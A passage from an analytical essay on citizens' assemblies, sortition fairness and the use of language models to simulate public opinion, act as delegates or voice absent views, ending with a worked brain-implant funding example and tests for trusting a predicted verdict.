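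Plainer language might help more people take part. Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, describes an EU-funded project that uses language models to simplify official documents for people with intellectual disabilities, older people and migrants. The project found that over 90% of the sentences it assessed from the European Parliament and the United Nations needed simplifying. This use of AI doesn't involve predicting what people think, but it may still put some of them off. Sharoff cites a study of 1,850 Germans who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it.

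Quotas can correct only for traits that organizers measure. In *Representative Personalities?*, Bechtold, Gangl and colleagues (2024) found that people who accepted a standard invitation to an Austrian assembly differed from the population in how much control they believed they had over their own lives. A quota for this belief would require a questionnaire, and volunteers might answer dishonestly to improve their chances of selection. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) studies how to limit what volunteers could gain by misreporting.

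Another approach is to estimate how likely each volunteer was to accept the invitation, then give a higher chance of selection to those who resemble people who usually decline. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) did this using data from a real panel and public surveys. Like survey reweighting, the method assumes that a volunteer can stand in for similar people who refused.

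The draw can also be unfair. Panels have quotas on several traits at once, and some volunteers have combinations of traits that are hard to fit in. Flanigan and colleagues (2021) examined ten panels and found that in nine of them, an older program that added members one at a time gave some volunteers almost no chance of being selected. For one panel, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 seats, and the average chance was 6.4%, but at least one person's was 0.03% or less. The researchers' program, LEXIMIN, designs a lottery over complete panels that makes the lowest individual chance as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. It gave everyone in the same pool at least a 2.6% chance. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) proposes choosing with equal probability among all the panels that meet the quotas, which leaves organizers no room to favor anyone.

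Even a fairly drawn panel can be too small to mirror the public. Spada and Peixoto (2025), in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens’ Assemblies*, report that the median panel in an international database has 40 members. If 60% of the public favors a policy, supporters could easily make up between 45% and 75% of a random panel that size. In *How representative is it really?*, Kyle Redman replies that panels can require 80% support for any recommendation. That rule makes a panel unlikely to endorse something most people reject, at least before discussion changes anyone's mind. But a policy that 75% of the public supports would have only about a 30% chance of having the necessary 32 supporters on a random panel of 40.

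Spada and Peixoto would rather defend random selection as a way to stop organized minorities from taking over. When the Obama White House let anyone submit and vote on questions for the president, seven of the ten most popular questions about the budget concerned legalizing marijuana, after a lobby group ran a campaign. A lottery would have prevented this kind of takeover, even if the panel didn't mirror the country.

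The lottery itself may affect who takes part less than the recruitment effort that goes with it. DemocracySpot mentions a study that compared random invitations with an open invitation in otherwise similar processes and found little difference in who was included. Unlike ordinary hearings, assemblies often spend tens of thousands of dollars on recruitment and pay their members. Quotas seem to matter too. Lisbon's assembly had none, and *Who Participates in Deliberative Democracy (and Does it Matter)?* found that its members were more educated and more often had white-collar jobs, much like elected officials. In a survey experiment with 1,308 people, *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs* found that even a minor bias in a panel's membership substantially reduced the legitimacy it added to a decision, and a larger bias could remove the gain.

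### A prediction as an alarm

A model could help officials notice when a public process has gone wrong. They would use it to predict the public's view before a hearing, then compare the prediction with the balance of opinion in the room. If the gap was large, they would look for the people who were missing and ask for their views. The prediction would not count toward the decision, so an error would lead only to an unnecessary survey or a failure to notice that people were missing.

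Officials would need to know how large a gap should worry them. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, show how to work this out from past questions with known results. For each question, they calculate the margin of error as if the simulated answers came from the same number of real people, then widen it somewhat. They increase the number of simulated answers until the ranges miss the real results too often, and keep the largest number before that happens. If that number is 25, the margin on a new question is at least 20 points. Generating 10,000 answers instead would only make the margin look smaller.

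A check that flags only gaps of more than 20 points would miss many smaller ones. It could still flag a gap as large as the 40 points between public commenters and referendum voters on housing in Massachusetts, if the model predicted the voters reasonably well.

Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, compared the accuracy of sixteen models with that of random samples of people, as Peng and colleagues did for digital twins. On 250 poll questions asked after the models were trained, the least accurate model matched a sample of 7 people and the most accurate matched a sample of 49. On a question that splits the public evenly, samples of those sizes have typical errors of 19 and 7 percentage points. Even the best model was unreliable on some questions. On older surveys, a tenth of the questions accounted for half of its squared error.

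The survey that follows an alarm will show if the hearing was representative after all, but a missed alarm is harder to notice because no survey follows. Digital twins have tended to be more favorable to technology than the people they copy, so if enthusiasts fill a hearing on a new device, the model's prediction may match their views and no alarm will sound. Officials should therefore also survey the public in a random selection of cases without an alarm. If they can't afford many interviews, they should concentrate them on questions where the model is likely to help least. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) suggests that a model might capture people's willingness to pay extra for an oat-milk latte but be misleading about their views on banning gas stoves.

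### Voicing missing views in the room

A model can also show participants objections that absent people might raise. *The Empty Chair* (Fulay and Roy, 2025) reports a trial of this at a three-day assembly where 19 students discussed how their university should reduce its carbon emissions. The organizers had not selected the students at random, and most already cared about the subject. In a one-hour session, groups of four or five drafted questions for a panel of experts while a tool transcribed their conversation. GPT-4o then invented three people whose views were missing from the discussion, such as the owner of a small local business. For a character the students chose, it wrote what that person would disagree with, what the discussion had left out, and a question for the experts.

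The students said the tool raised points they had overlooked. One group decided to ask how the university's policies would affect small businesses nearby, much as an invented business owner had. But the students left out most of the generated questions, and some of them thought the questions were too general or already on their list. They also reported more empathy for people who disagreed with them than before the assembly. They had spent the rest of the day talking to each other, though, and there was no control group, so the tool may not have been the cause.

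Fulay and Roy did not ask any business owners or university staff whether the characters resembled them. Some of these people would have been easy to find. For example, one common character was a maintenance worker at the university, and the organizers could have invited a real one. A student remarked that such workers know more than the president about where waste occurs.

The researchers also influenced who counted as missing by telling the model to look for university staff, local residents and others whom the policies would affect, and to include at least one person with little interest in sustainability. Those instructions were sensible, but different ones would have produced different characters. Still, participants can reject a character's argument on the spot, so this influence is easier to resist than a designer's influence over a predicted total.

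One student worried that the tool could stifle diverse voices by "acting as a poor substitute" for bringing people in. Organizers could reduce that risk by inviting real people like the characters it generates. If the tool generates a shopkeeper on the first day, for example, they would invite a real shopkeeper to attend on the second.

### AI delegates

An AI delegate takes part in a discussion or vote on behalf of a named person, who can inspect and correct it. In favor of such delegates, AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* argues that people elect representatives because they can't all take part in every decision, but that a digital proxy could follow every issue on the ballot and vote as its owner would.

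Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, define a faithful delegate by the outcome it produces. It doesn't have to use the person's words. Roughly, it is faithful if this quantity is close to zero:

the largest difference, across the decision procedures considered, between participants' expected payoffs with the delegate and without it

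A payoff here is how well the outcome satisfies a participant's preferences.

Jarrett and colleagues tested delegates on the criticism step of a process for finding consensus. In that process, British participants in groups of three to five wrote opinions on a political question, a language model drafted a joint statement, the participants criticized it, and the model revised it. In the test, delegates wrote the criticisms instead, using each person's opening opinion. When trained delegates replaced a whole group, the participants' estimated agreement with the final statement fell little or not at all. Those estimates came from another model, not from the participants. Jarrett and colleagues built the delegates for simulations and do not propose them as substitutes for human accountability.

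When a delegate replaced only one person, a model's comparison of the final statements showed little difference between trained and untrained delegates. Jarrett and colleagues think this was because the drafting model tended to disregard unusual criticisms. If so, internal exclusion can make a delegate look better than it is when delegates are judged by outcomes. If a process ignores a dissenter, a delegate that misstates her view doesn't change the outcome and therefore counts as faithful, unless the test also includes procedures that would have taken her view into account.

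*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where 159 AI agents have taken part in 140 deliberations. Each agent interviews its user and keeps notes on her values. At intervals she chooses, it looks for discussions that its notes seem to cover. It then writes an opinion for her and ranks the consensus statements that agents have proposed, possibly without her knowing that the discussion is happening.

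Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within each discussion were, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Opinions written without the user averaged 0.745, and those that followed an interview about the topic averaged 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions written without the user began with the same phrase. The agents seem to have filled gaps in their notes with the model's usual answer. However, only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and the people interviewed may already have had more distinctive views. Agents with longer notes wrote slightly more similar opinions.

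Users could change anything their agents had written, and a weekly email pointed out an action that might misrepresent them. Of the 91 users whose agents on the site had submitted an opinion, only 8 ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied or may not have looked. Users who objected often toned down a claim, for example by changing "essential" to "supporting", or added a position that the agent had left out. These problems may be partly due to the agents' instructions, which banned "however" and other hedges. A correction usually updated the agent's notes for the future, but users had to find and change each earlier opinion with the same mistake themselves.

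Fewer than one in ten Habermolt users corrected their agent, even though they had chosen to have one. People who never asked for an agent would probably correct it even less often. This weakens the case that people like Marta, the night-shift cleaner, could authorize predictions by checking them.

AI delegates that worked well would bring other risks. Gudiño-Rosero warns that people who trust their digital twins may stop trying to understand what they are voting on, and that a government could use the same system to monitor or control them. Fulay and colleagues call AI representatives "incorruptible" and worry that powerful companies could capture an assembly of investors. But whoever runs the delegates could influence all of them at once by changing their instructions, whereas a company would have to win over an assembly's members separately.

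### Acting on the prediction alone

A government that relied only on the predicted verdict would save a great deal of time and money, but it would no longer collect the real opinions that are its best means of discovering errors.

Outsiders who ran a different model would probably get the same mistakes. Bang and colleagues found that when the best model was wrong by more than five points, the second best was wrong in the same direction 93% of the time. On older surveys, combining all sixteen models gave an estimate as informative as answers from 25 respondents, compared with 23 for the best model alone. For the best model, that number fell to between 13 and 17 on surveys in Africa and Latin America, where people have probably written less of the text that models learn from.

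A discussion among simulated citizens wouldn't solve this. In a pilot study for *The Deliberative Deficit*, groups of models with deliberately varied personas came to share the same considerations, but their preferences did not converge in the same way. The study concludes that such personas don't reproduce human deliberation.

### A brain implant and three conflicting figures

A hypothetical health service is deciding whether to pay for a brain implant that lets people with severe paralysis control a computer. At a public hearing, 70% of speakers oppose funding it. In a random survey of 400 adults, 45% oppose it. A language model predicts that 52% of the public opposes it, and the model's largest error for any group on earlier questions was 14 percentage points.

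Two of the three figures show a majority against, but officials shouldn't count them as two votes to one. The survey is much the best evidence of what the public thinks. Its margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 400) = 0.049, or about 5 points

Opposition is therefore probably between 40% and 50%, provided the people who answered resemble those who refused. If most of the people contacted refused, officials should check this by visiting some of them.

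Bang and colleagues show how to add the model's prediction. If a model is worth *r* respondents, officials can treat its prediction as *r* extra people. Assume that this one is as good as the best they tested on new polls, which was worth 49:

(400 × 45% + 49 × 52%) ÷ 449 = 45.8%

The model moves the estimate by less than a percentage point and narrows the margin of error from 4.9 to 4.6 points, about as much as 49 more interviews would. The model would have to carry as much weight as 1,000 respondents to raise the estimate to 50%.

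The hearing's 70% deserves no weight as an estimate of public opinion, because the speakers chose to take part, but their reasons may deserve a lot. Suppose a nurse pointed out that the manufacturer could go bankrupt and leave patients with unsupported implants in their heads. If the survey didn't mention this, its 45% may reflect the views of people who had never heard the best objection. Officials should find out whether the nurse is right and, if so, put the point to a new sample.

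Officials should next consult the people who might receive the implant. If these are 1% of adults, the survey reached about four of them. If the model's 14-point error was for disabled people, the model can't fill that gap, because asking about 13 randomly chosen members of the group would be as accurate (0.25 ÷ 0.14² = 12.8). Interviewing 100 would reduce the margin of error to 10 points. Officials should include people who have used a similar implant and people who turned one down, because Oregon's survey showed how badly outsiders can misjudge life with a disability.

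They should also ask patients whose treatment the money would otherwise pay for. A woman waiting for a hip replacement has no obvious reason to attend a hearing about brain implants, just as future tenants in Massachusetts had no reason to attend meetings about a particular building.

The model may be more useful for estimating the views of larger groups. In Bang and colleagues' tests, the strongest model alone was as accurate as surveying 27 members of a demographic or political group. When it was also given the real result for the whole population, it was as accurate as surveying 163. The health service could give the model its survey result and ask for an estimate for people over 65, since the survey might have reached only 80 of them. But the improvement depends on an accurate overall result, and the survey's 5-point margin is fairly wide. The tests also didn't cover groups as small and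 unusual as people with severe paralysis.

If 80% of potential users want the implant and 45% of taxpayers don't, officials still have to decide how much each group's view should count before choosing whether to fund it.

### If no survey is possible

If the manufacturer's offer expired tomorrow, there would be no time for a survey. The prediction would then be the best evidence about the public as a whole, but it would still be weak. If the model is as informative as 49 survey respondents, its estimate of 52% opposed has a margin of error of about 14 points, so true opposition could be anywhere from 38% to 66%. If it is only as informative as 7 respondents, the margin is 37 points. A very good model would give officials a reason to doubt the hearing's 70%, but it wouldn't show which side has the majority.

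A few telephone calls would help more than usual, because officials can combine the answers with a model's prediction. When Bang and colleagues combined models with 20 real respondents, the result was as accurate as asking 43 respondents without a model. With 100 respondents, it was as accurate as asking 123. The models added the equivalent of about 23 respondents each time, so they help most when officials can ask only a few people. If officials can reach even 20 randomly chosen adults this evening, they should. They can also call a patients' organization, which might already know what its members think.

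Officials should prefer a decision they can reverse, because they can't tell what the public wants. They could sign a one-year contract for a small number of patients, then run a survey and convene a randomly selected panel before deciding whether to renew it. The health service can let the contract end, but a patient with a device in her brain may not be able to reverse her treatment, so the contract should guarantee that she gets support for as long as she has the implant.

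No later survey will correct a prediction of what people not yet born would decide, so officials should instead consider those people's more predictable interests, such as the cost of maintaining old implants.

### Tests for a predicted verdict

Before officials give a predicted verdict any weight, it should pass these tests:

1. Officials have asked as many of the people concerned as time allows, and use the model only to add to those answers.
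2. The operator published the question, the population, any idealization and the aggregation rule before running the model, and discloses every run.
3. The model has done well on similar questions whose results appeared after its training. Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 345 respondents on one long-running American survey but only 13 to 79 on six other sets of questions, and Bang and colleagues suspect that it had memorized some of the answers.
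4. The model beats cheap alternatives. Copying another population's answer to the same question was worth 10 respondents, more than any of the five open models, and for questions that a weekly poll repeated, the earlier result was worth 286.
5. The operator has measured group error for the people with most at stake and for people who rarely answer surveys. The verdict stays the same when each group's figure moves by its likely error, which the 52% in the implant case would not.
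6. The verdict also survives other reasonable wordings and aggregation rules.
7. People can see and correct what the model predicts about them, and can appeal to someone outside the project who has the power to stop the decision.
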